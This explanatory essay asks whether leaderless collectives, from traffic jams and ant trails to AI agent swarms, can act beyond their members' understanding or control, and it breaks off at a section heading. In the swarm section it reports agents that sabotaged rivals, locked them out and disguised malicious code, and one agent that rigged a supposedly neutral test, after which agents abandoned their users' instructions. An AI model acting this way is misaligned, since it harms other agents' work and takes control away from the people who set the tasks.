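# Whether a Leaderless Collective Can Act Beyond Its Members' Understanding or Control

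## What the question asks

A distributed collective is a set of people, animals or machines, called its members, whose joint behaviour arises from many local interactions. Ant colonies and markets are old examples. A newer one is the swarm, in which many AI agents work at once and influence one another, with or without a coordinator. Collectives often produce results that no member planned, and biologists, economists and computer scientists have long studied how. A harder question is whether a collective with no leader, and nothing else at its centre to keep its goals consistent, can act in ways that its members neither understand nor control.

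### A jam that no driver intends

Some traffic jams form without an accident, roadworks or a junction. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, produced one on a flat circular track 230 metres round. They spaced 22 cars evenly and asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h while following the car ahead safely. Traffic flowed freely at first, but the gaps between cars became increasingly uneven, and within minutes five cars had bunched into a jam. The jam travelled backwards round the track at roughly 20 km/h, the usual speed of jams on real highways. Cars kept leaving at its front and joining at its back, so the jam continued even as the cars in it changed.

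High traffic density causes the jams. A driver who gets too close to the car in front slows down, and the driver behind has to react. These disturbances die away below a critical density and grow above it. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, repeated the test with 10 to 40 cars on a 314-metre ring inside a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer and jammed with 28 or more, which puts the threshold between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. The earlier track, with 22 cars, was above this threshold at about 0.096.

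Nobody on the track wanted a jam or gave orders that led to one. It is less obvious whether the jam was also beyond the drivers' understanding and control, because "understanding" and "control" can each mean several things.

### Leaders and seats of coherence

The ring of drivers is leaderless, meaning no member directs the whole group. Krause's encyclopedia entry *Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes decentralised groups as ones where no member has global control or complete information.

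A leaderless group can still be well organised. A committee of equals, for example, might settle every dispute by majority vote and treat the result as binding. Unlike the drivers, the committee has a way to choose between its members' incompatible goals, and the losing side acts on the choice too. A central seat of coherence is a member or fixed procedure that reconciles a group's goals and actions, so a leader and a binding vote both count. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give procedures like this vote an important role in their account of group agency.

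It can be hard to see where a group makes its decisions. Many animal groups decide by quorum, which Krause describes as the rest of the group adopting an option once enough individuals support it. No animal has to count the votes or announce a result. A quorum rule is a borderline case because it can settle where a colony will nest but doesn't make this week's choice consistent with last week's. Voting rules also vary in this respect. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) measures how far different rules make a set of voters behave like a single agent.

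A leaderless group can baffle its own members and still have a central way of making decisions. If it votes, the voting rule may determine what the group does, as a leader otherwise would.

### Effects, solutions and goals

Emergence occurs when the interactions of a group's members produce a group-level pattern that no member shows alone. Weak emergence is the narrower case where the pattern follows from those interactions but can be derived only by simulating them. A traffic jam is emergent, since no single car is a jam. But groups that show emergent patterns can be doing very different kinds of things, and the term does little to distinguish them.

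The jam solves no problem for anyone, but a shoal of fish looking for dark water solves one. Each fish can sense only the light where it is, and no fish works out in which direction the water gets darker, yet the shoal moves that way, and Krause reports that larger shoals do it better. This is collective intelligence, a group's ability to solve problems, sometimes better than its members could alone. By Krause's fairly strict standard, the members must gather information at least partly independently, process it through social interaction, and reach a solution that an isolated individual could not have reached.

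Pursuing a goal is a further step. Jørgensen and colleagues ascribe collective agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Their definition depends only on behaviour and doesn't require a group mind, a leader or a shared objective. They give the examples of an improvising jazz ensemble, which coordinates without a leader, and a market, whose buyers and sellers want different things. A traffic jam doesn't meet the definition in any interesting sense, because drivers' reactions to the car ahead already predict the jam's movement well, and supposing that the jam wants to travel backwards adds nothing to the prediction.

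*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI systems, between emergent capabilities and emergent goals. Emergent capabilities let a group overcome the limits of its individual systems, such as narrow expertise or poor long-term memory. Emergent goals, such as self-preservation, might be useful to a collective even where they are useless to each member. The paper calls the whole discussion "necessarily quite speculative". Evidence for the capabilities is not evidence for the goals, because a swarm could become far better than any of its agents at a task that a person gave it and still have no aim beyond that task.

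### What members may fail to understand

A member of a collective may not know the group's goal, if it has one, what produces the group's behaviour, what the member itself contributes, or what outcome is coming. Some members know none of these things. *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a neuron, which is unaware of how it works, how its neighbours work, and what end its activity contributes to.

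In people, the four do not always occur together. A driver may know exactly how jams form without knowing that her own braking a minute ago contributed to the one she is sitting in. Knowing the mechanism is also not always enough to predict the outcome. In the stadium experiment, Tadaki and colleagues saw both free and jammed flow in sessions with 28 to 30 cars, so a physicist who knew the theory and had counted the cars could not have predicted from the density alone which would occur. On the first day, speeds did not become more uneven as cars were added, which the researchers attribute to the drivers being extremely cautious. Probably none of those drivers could have seen this effect from behind the wheel.

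The question also depends on whether "beyond the members' understanding" means beyond each member individually or beyond all of them together. The first is a weaker condition, and logicians define the difference precisely. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines a group as having distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact. An example in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) involves two mothers, Alice and Betty, whose daughters may each be at the playground or at the library. Each girl has promised to phone her own mother if she is at the playground without the other. If neither phone rings, Alice can conclude that if her daughter is at the playground, Betty's is too, and Betty can conclude the converse. Neither mother knows that the girls are together,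 but it follows from their two conclusions combined.

A group has distributed knowledge of everything that any member knows, but it can also have distributed knowledge of facts that no member knows. A fact beyond the members' pooled knowledge is therefore beyond each of them, while a fact that none of them knows may be one they could learn by talking to each other. Halpern and Moses mention deadlock in a computer network as a practical case. The machines' states together imply that the network is stuck, though no single machine's state does, and a detection algorithm gets that information to at least one machine.

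Combining what a group's members know takes much more work in practice than in formal logic. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) notes that distributed knowledge can also be read as the knowledge of a third party outside the group who has access to what every member knows. An overseer, meaning someone outside the collective who is responsible for it or tries to direct it, such as a regulator or an AI developer, would like to be in roughly that position. But the logician's third party draws every conclusion that the information supports, while a developer with a complete log of what ten thousand agents wrote to one another may still miss some of those conclusions.

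What people understand can also change over time. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. The jam was probably opaque to the drivers in the first sense, but it is hardly beyond human understanding, since the physicists' account of it fits in a paragraph. Humphreys's example of essential opacity is the computer simulation, whose steps are too fast and numerous for any person or group to follow in practice. He contrasts this with scientific work divided among many specialists, which no one person fully understands but the group can check.

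Applying these definitions to collectives requires two cautions. First, opacity depends on who is looking. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that it comes in degrees and that people may be able to reduce it by changing how they work with a process. Second, Humphreys's standard is demanding. Someone can understand why a jam formed without knowing what each of the 22 cars did, so a process may be opaque in his sense yet understood well enough to manage.

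### Whose control

Control is the ability to change or stop what the collective does, reliably and in time. A single member, the members acting together, or an overseer may have it.

A single driver can have a surprising amount of control over a traffic jam. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) recreated the ring with 21 or 22 cars and let a jam form. They then had one car hold close to the average speed of the traffic, slowing only when safety required it. When a computer controlled that car's speed, the variation in speed across all the cars fell by about 80 per cent at the best setting. The wave came back when the researchers raised the target speed from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, and also when they switched the controller off. In another run, a trained human driver cut the variation by half. He used a target speed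 that an observer outside the ring had worked out from the previous lap, so he relied on someone else's understanding of the traffic. In a third run, the controller estimated the right speed from the car's own recent motion, without outside help.

On an open road, one car influences traffic only over a limited distance. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) tested a single automated car in the morning rush on a four-lane highway near Nashville. Over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car, speed variance was half that in front, but the oscillations reappeared after about 600 metres.

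These results suggest that any of the drivers in 2008 might have stopped the original jam, given the right speed and permission to let a gap open. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between what agents cannot do and what they merely do not do. Wang works in Coalition Logic, a formal language for what groups can bring about, and counts a group as unable to ensure an outcome if, whatever its members do together, the remaining agents could respond in a way that prevents it. By that standard even the trained driver lacked control, because his method relied on the others driving normally and would have failed if his neighbours had braked at random.

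Members can jointly control an outcome that none of them controls alone. In Matching Pennies, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) points out that neither player alone can guarantee a match or a mismatch, but together they can guarantee either. One player's lack of control does not mean the other has it. As with knowledge, if a large group cannot ensure something, neither can any smaller group within it, but the reverse does not hold.

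Overseers act on the collective from outside. Stern and colleagues list the usual tools for highways as variable speed limits on overhead signs and traffic signals on entrance ramps. They note that this fixed equipment is expensive, which limits how finely it can control traffic along a road. An overseer's control of AI agents often depends on the agents being corrigible, meaning willing to let the people responsible correct them or switch them off. Whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible is a separate question.

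### The claim at its weakest and strongest

Each of these distinctions gives the claim an easier version and a harder one.

| | Weakest form | Strongest form |
|---|---|---|
| What the group does | It has an effect that no member planned | It pursues a goal that no member holds |
| What holds it together | No leader, though perhaps a binding procedure | No leader and no other seat of coherence |
| Who fails to understand | Each member taken singly, at the time | All the members, even after pooling what they know and with time to study it |
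| Who lacks control | Each member taken singly | The members acting together, and any overseer |

The weakest form is easy to satisfy. A ring of drivers who do not know the trick of holding an average speed comes close to it, which nobody finds alarming. Most real cases will fall between the columns, and a case can be strong in one row and weak in another. For example, every trader and regulator who tried to stop a market crash might fail, even if the market had not pursued any goal.

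The strongest form, in the last row, raises a difficulty. A collective's behaviour consists of what its members do. In Wang's logic, if only the members' actions affect the outcome, then an outcome they cannot jointly ensure is one that no combination of their actions would produce. A group literally beyond its members' joint control therefore could not have behaved otherwise, whatever they did. But the logic covers a single round of choices and leaves out what the members know. Real members have to discover which joint action would work, agree on it and carry it out in time, and they could lose control of the group at any of those steps.

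## How groups solve problems without a leader

A group without a leader can still find a joint action that works, settle on it and carry it out in time. Its members may do this by leaving traces for one another, pooling separate judgements or responding to prices.

Leonard and Levin (2022), in *Collective intelligence as a public good*, measure collective intelligence as the difference between what a group achieves and what its members could achieve on their own, after accounting for resources used, such as attention and energy. But "on their own" is ambiguous. A team of ten may beat its average member and do worse than its most skilled one. It may also beat every member and still do no better than ten people working separately, if someone collects their answers and keeps the best.

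### Traces in the environment

Many ants lay a chemical called a pheromone as they walk, and tend to follow the trails that other ants have laid. Biologists call this kind of coordination through traces *stigmergy*. Deneubourg, Aron and colleagues (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the Argentine ant*, studied it by giving colonies a bridge with two branches of equal length. A simple rule fitted the ants' choices at the fork:

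P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

P(A) is the chance that the next ant takes branch A. On the right, A and B are the numbers of ants that have already crossed by each branch, a proxy for the pheromone there. The constant k sets how much trail it takes to sway an ant. When k is large, the first few crossings have little effect. The exponent n sets how sharply ants favour the stronger trail. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for n matched the experiments.

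Suppose 30 ants have crossed by A and 10 by B. Then (20 + 30)^2 is 2,500 and (20 + 10)^2 is 900, so the next ant takes A with probability 2,500/3,400, or about 74 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other counts, with k still at 20.

| Earlier crossings by A and B | Chance of A if n = 1 | Chance of A if n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 51% | 52% |
| 30 and 10 | 63% | 74% |
| 100 and 10 | 80% | 94% |
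| 300 and 10 | 91% | 99% |

When n is 1, traffic settles into a split that depends on chance and is usually not far from even. A small lead reinforces itself when n is 2, until nearly every ant uses the same branch. If the branches are equal, the chance choices of the first ants determine which branch that is.

*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and colleagues, 1989) showed that when the branches differ in length, the same rule can lead a colony to the shorter one. Ants on the short branch reach the food and return sooner, so that branch gathers more crossings in the same time, and its stronger trail attracts more ants. No ant compares the two lengths or needs to remember anything, because the trail records earlier crossings. But when the researchers opened the short branch only after the colony had marked the long one, most of the ants stayed on the long one because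 the same feedback kept reinforcing its trail.

### Pooled judgements

Ants on a trail copy each other, but majority voting works best when voters decide independently. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. If each juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right more often than any one juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows.

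If five members vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. Exactly three members are right with probability 10 × 0.6^3 × 0.4^2, or 34.6 per cent, because there are ten ways to pick the three. Exactly four are right 25.9 per cent of the time, and all five 7.8 per cent. With 101 such members, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each member were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of five would be right only 32 per cent of the time.

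Correlated errors remove the gain from majority voting. If all five members take their opinion from one newspaper that is right 60 per cent of the time, the vote is also right 60 per cent of the time, and adding a thousand more readers changes nothing. The group can even do worse than its members. If half the questions are easy and each member gets 90 per cent of them right, while the other half are misleading and each member gets only 30 per cent right, each member averages 60 per cent. A majority vote of the five gets 99 per cent of the easy questions right but only 16 per cent of the misleading ones, an average of just under 58 per cent. A very large group would average about 50 per cent, because it would get nearly all the misleading questions wrong.

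A majority vote can also be less accurate than the group's best member. If one of the five is right 75 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, a simple majority is right about 73 per cent of the time, so the group would do better to ask the expert. Giving the expert three votes raises the figure to 76 per cent, slightly better than the expert alone, but the group first has to know who the expert is.

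Real groups sometimes come close to Condorcet's conditions. Krause recounts the statistician Francis Galton's finding that the median of about 800 independent guesses at an ox's weight fell within 1 per cent of the truth. Fish at the water's surface pool their judgements without voting. They have to dive when a bird attacks and ignore one that only flies over. Larger shoals dive more often in real attacks without reacting to more false alarms. Krause adds that social influence and self-interest can spoil a group's judgement.

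### Prices

Voting suits a question that everyone faces. The economist Friedrich Hayek studied a different problem, in which each person knows something about their own circumstances and nobody could collect it all. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that an economy depends on this local knowledge, such as which machine is idle or which supplier has spare stock, and that much of it would be out of date by the time it reached a central planner.

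Hayek's example was tin. Suppose a mine closes and the price rises from 20 to 25 dollars a kilo (figures are only for illustration). A can maker that could replace tin with another metal for 22 dollars a kilo now switches. An electronics firm whose cheapest substitute would cost 40 keeps buying tin. The scarce tin goes to the use where it is most expensive to replace. Neither firm knows about the mine or the other firm, and each needs to know only the price of tin and its own business.

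Later experiments tested how much of this depends on clever traders. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) describes a market of computer programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss. The programs still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, roughly as human traders did in the same kind of market. This suggests that the market's efficiency came mostly from the auction's rules. It also complicates the idea that a leaderless market has no centre, because somebody had to set and enforce those rules, even though they do not reconcile the traders' goals.

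Engineers have proved a related result for sensor networks. In a problem that Leonard and Levin describe, each sensor takes noisy measurements of part of a changing signal. A central unit with all the measurements could estimate the whole signal better than any sensor alone. The sensors can match that accuracy by averaging information with a few neighbours, provided that a path links every pair of sensors and that updates are frequent enough. The proof assumes that the signal follows a known linear process. Hayek had no such guarantee for markets, where people may withhold what they know and prices leave out costs that neither buyer nor seller pays, such as pollution.

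### Ants and people with the same load

A group's ability is difficult to compare with an individual's because the two rarely face the same task. A neuron, for example, never has to solve the problems that a brain does. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* proposes puzzles that either an individual or a group could attempt. It suggests moving loads through tight passages, because longhorn crazy ants carry small items alone and large ones in teams.

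Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. Ants and people had to move a T-shaped load through two narrow openings between three chambers, which takes a series of turns in the right order. The researchers built the maze in several sizes and tested single ants, groups of about seven and groups of about 80, as well as single people, groups of six to nine and groups of 26. They barred some of the human groups from speaking or gesturing and had them wear masks and sunglasses, so that members communicated mainly by pushing and pulling, as the ants did.

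Larger groups of ants did better at the puzzle. A single ant cannot understand the puzzle's shape, but a large team kept its load moving in a consistent direction after the load hit a wall, so the team explored the maze instead of jiggling back and forth in one corner. The study describes this shared direction of motion as a short-term memory that the team has but no single ant does.

People did better than ants on average because they could see how the puzzle worked and rule out useless moves. But being in a group did not help them much, and groups that could not talk did worse than individuals. Each person probably had a plan, and without speech the easiest one to agree on was the most obvious, pulling the load towards the exit, which leads to a dead end. The comparison is a little unfair to people, who usually coordinate by talking and have little practice doing it through the forces on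 a heavy object. Still, it shows that adding intelligent members does not necessarily make a group better at solving problems if they have no good way to combine their ideas.

### A general factor for human groups

Groups that combine ideas well might do better at many different tasks. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general intelligence factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. In their first study, one factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation between groups, and the next accounted for 18 per cent. A group's score on the first factor was only weakly related to its members'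 average or highest intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they shared speaking turns more evenly.

Other researchers soon disputed both the factor and its causes. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from several studies and argued that scores on different tasks were not correlated strongly enough to support a general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no support for an effect of turn-taking.

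In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. This is by far the largest body of evidence, so the factor is hard to dismiss as a fluke of the first samples. It is less certain how much individual ability contributes, because estimates have varied with the tasks and people studied.

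Even if the factor were well established, it would not show whether groups outperform their best members, because it only compares groups with one another. The top-ranked group could still score below its best member working alone.

### Swarms of AI agents

AI agents make some of these comparisons easier, since a researcher can run copies of one model together or separately. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several such experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They had identical instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which findings counted, but no agent directed the search.

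The swarm, using a model called Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Independent agents, each assigned a place to look, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the swarm and 310,000 for the independent agents, but the two groups used different amounts of tokens overall and searched different places. The independent agents had to look in the core code, while about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the number of tokens per flaw to be comparable. The swarm may therefore have gained mainly from being free to choose where to search. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both found far more than the independent agents alone.

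A flaw that one agent misses does little harm to another agent's search, but software projects are harder when their parts depend on each other. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a web-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and every game was bad. With two older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the finished project fell steeply as the swarm grew, because changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running two newer models avoided most conflicts by keeping largely to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared work and still had a high share of their changes accepted. Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference.

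The study also shows that correlated errors arise in swarms because copies of one model with similar instructions tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, and in a pricing game agents matched one another's prices to the penny without a private channel. In another run, agents competing for limited computing capacity sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Condorcet's theorem assumes that jurors judge independently, which copies of the same model may not do.

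Another test gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. The right answer was what logicians call distributed knowledge, because the group could work it out by pooling its facts. After discussion and a vote, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of most of these models did worse than chance because they based their choice on what everyone already knew.

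Anthropic then gave three copies of the same model conflicting goals. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first about the other two. With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the rest or did not settle within four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others.

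These agents began without any procedure for choosing between their goals. In several Mythos 5 runs they created one by agreeing to test the finished programs against each other and keep the fastest. The agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version. When its version won, the other agents gave up their users' instructions and accepted the result. A leaderless group can thus create a shared procedure for deciding between its members' goals, and the people who gave the instructions may have no say in it.

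### Better than the same members working apart

Anthropic's search for flaws did not show how much of the result came from cooperation and how much from extra work in more places. A fairer test compares a group with the same number of individuals working separately. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* did this with small monkeys. The researchers compared real groups with virtual groups, which they made by pooling the scores of animals tested alone. The real groups were more likely to solve the problems and did so faster. Their members also kept trying for longer, especially on complex tasks after a companion had found the solution.

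*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with agents working alone on 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and putting mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The agents in a team had equal standing and shared a forum. On a task of classifying the points in a network, lone agents averaged 52.1, the best of ten lone agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. Teams beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks. Both setups ran the same number of agents for the same time, so the gain on those tasks came from what the agents told each other.

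Making more separate attempts raises the expected best score only slowly. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N), so going from ten attempts to 100 adds about one standard deviation. On the network task, working in a team of ten raised the mean score by 2.3 standard deviations.

Results did not keep improving as teams grew. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, the best of ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. On two of those tasks, the large team did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Wang and colleagues think the cause is copying. In one team, after an agent found the best solution so far, six of the eight others submitted the same one in under ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly but leaves few agents looking for a better one. The ants'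 trail has the same weakness. The evidence on large teams is thin, however, with one to five runs for each size, and in the largest teams the forum's index showed only the newest and unread posts.

On the three tasks Wang and colleagues highlight, adding a manager made teams of ten do worse, even worse than independent agents. But the workers in the managed teams could not talk to one another and had to wait for the manager to pass on findings. The experiment therefore shows the harm done by a bottleneck, not how a team would do with both a manager and a forum.

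Some teams solve problems that lone agents do not. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents unfamiliar computer games without instructions. The agents shared a log and a set of files, so they too coordinated through traces. No lone agent finished the game LP85 in 64 attempts, while teams of five finished it in 13 of 20. A lone agent with five times the usual allowance of moves could not match the teams, so extra moves alone do not explain their success.

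One agent's partial result can help another, as happened in a puzzle where agents had to fit irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most pieces already there, but its program ran too slowly to gain much. A second agent read the description, wrote a faster version and extended the search. A third also counted contact with the rectangle's sides. The final program scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working alone under the same time limit and a previous record of 0.894.

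Park and colleagues also found cases where teams had no advantage. Teams lag at first because coordination takes effort, and five agents sharing the number of moves allowed to one agent did worse than a single agent. Cooperation also brought no gain over separate attempts on a set of computer-terminal tasks. Agents may not have been able to tell which of two unfinished solutions to these tasks was better, whereas in the packing puzzle they could always compare scores.

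*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one AI agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning, giving each the same number of tokens for thinking. The single agent matched or beat the teams, except when it had trouble using all the text it was given. The paper attributes many reported gains from teams to extra computation. In programming, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams outperformed solo agents but cost more to run and took longer.

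These results are reasonably consistent. A group can beat its best member when one member's partial result changes what the others try next, members can recognise a good partial result, and each has enough time to explore. A question that one agent can reason through from start to finish meets few of these conditions, and a group working on it mostly repeats the same work.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

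The largest example so far comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow by proving that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth external force, can speed up without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its answer about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours. Work on the problem used 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens.

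Researchers led the agents working on the fluid problem, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 formed teams unprompted, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The researchers divided the agents on the fluid problem into groups and gave different groups different versions of the question. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem, for a fluid without viscosity, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They later used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Agents could coordinate freely within a group, so the result shows what such coordination can do when people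 outside the group choose the problem and redirect the work.

It is unclear how much the number of agents mattered. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gave most of the credit to the new model behind the agents. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried it because runs of that size are expensive.

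Other evidence suggests that much of a large swarm's advantage is speed. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to 10. A group of 100 was well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up with more time. The philosopher Toby Ord describes such diminishing returns with a parameter from economics, λ. In the usual form of the economic model, N workers progress N^λ times as fast as one, so λ is 1 if they never get in each other's way. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of one OpenAI model, about the same as for human teams. Ten agents would then work three to five times as fast as one, at ten times the cost per hour.

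## When philosophers count a group as an agent

A group can solve a problem together without having aims of its own. Philosophers of group agency ask when a group does have such aims, and whether they can differ from its members' aims. Christian List and Philip Pettit have given one of the most influential answers.

### Beliefs, goals and consistency

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an agent as something that has representations, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivations, which encode how it would like them to be, and that can act on its surroundings to get what it wants, given what it believes. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to fetch it meets all three conditions. The definition doesn't mention brains or consciousness, and List counts firms, courts, universities and states as agents.

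An agent's attitudes also have to fit together reasonably well. A company that plans for sales both to double and to halve has no sensible way to decide how many people to hire. The members can disagree, even bitterly, as long as the group still behaves like an agent, but it is difficult to combine their separate opinions into one consistent set.

### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, start from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q). Liability is then equivalent to "P and Q". Three judges vote as follows.

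| | P: valid contract? | Q: breach? | P and Q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. The court accepts that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, yet denies that the defendant is liable. This can happen because one pair of judges accepts P and another accepts Q, and only Judge 1 accepts both. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma.

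One solution is a premise-based procedure, in which the judges vote only on P and Q and the court infers the verdict from the results. The court's judgments are then consistent, but it finds the defendant liable even though two of its three judges think the defendant is not.

A group can even make a decision that all its members oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees own a company and are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects one of these claims and accepts the other two, and no two employees reject the same claim. Every claim passes by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure the company gives up the pay rise, although all three employees oppose doing so.

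This gives a precise sense in which a group's view can differ from its members' views. The members' judgments and the procedure together still determine what the group thinks, but nobody could work out the group's view on the pay rise from the members' views on the pay rise alone. Any of the employees could still understand the result by checking the count, and together they could scrap the procedure.

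### Why no even-handed rule works

Majority voting is only one way of combining judgments, so List and Pettit asked whether a better rule could avoid the problem. They wanted the group's judgments to be complete, meaning that it accepts each proposition or its negation, and consistent, meaning that it never accepts both. The judgments also had to be deductively closed, so that the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts. They then placed three conditions on the rule:

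- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

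They proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always produce complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people judging at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q".

The court example shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must treat equally supported propositions alike. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it has rejected the negation. But "P and Q" entails P, which the court has rejected.

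Any larger group with an odd number of members can split in a way that produces the same problem. With an even number, half the members might accept "P and Q" and half its negation, and the rule would make the group accept both or neither. Requiring a two-thirds majority or unanimity doesn't help, because those rules also give the same result for propositions with equal support.

### How groups stay consistent anyway

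Real groups avoid the theorem's result by giving up at least one of its conditions. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it treats premises and conclusions differently. It also requires the members to agree on which propositions are the premises. A judge who is sure that the defendant is not liable might prefer to start from that judgment and infer that one of the premises is false.

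A group can give up anonymity by letting one person decide. List and Pettit see a milder version in companies, where directors have implicit authority to keep the company's positions consistent but may face a shareholder revolt. A group can also give up completeness and accept only propositions that very large majorities support. With k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For P, Q and "P and Q" that is more than two-thirds, so the three judges would have to be unanimous and would decide nothing. List and Pettit warn that such a group would usually get nothing done.

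Ordinary majority voting can sometimes avoid the problem, depending on how the members' opinions are distributed. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The person in the middle then always agrees with the majority. Since that person's judgments are consistent, so are the group's.

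Groups also have to stay consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Unless the party is willing to borrow, its earlier votes commit it to cuts that most of its members may never have wanted. The party needs some way to notice the conflict, and then either make the cuts or revise an earlier decision.

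### Whether an agent needs a seat of coherence

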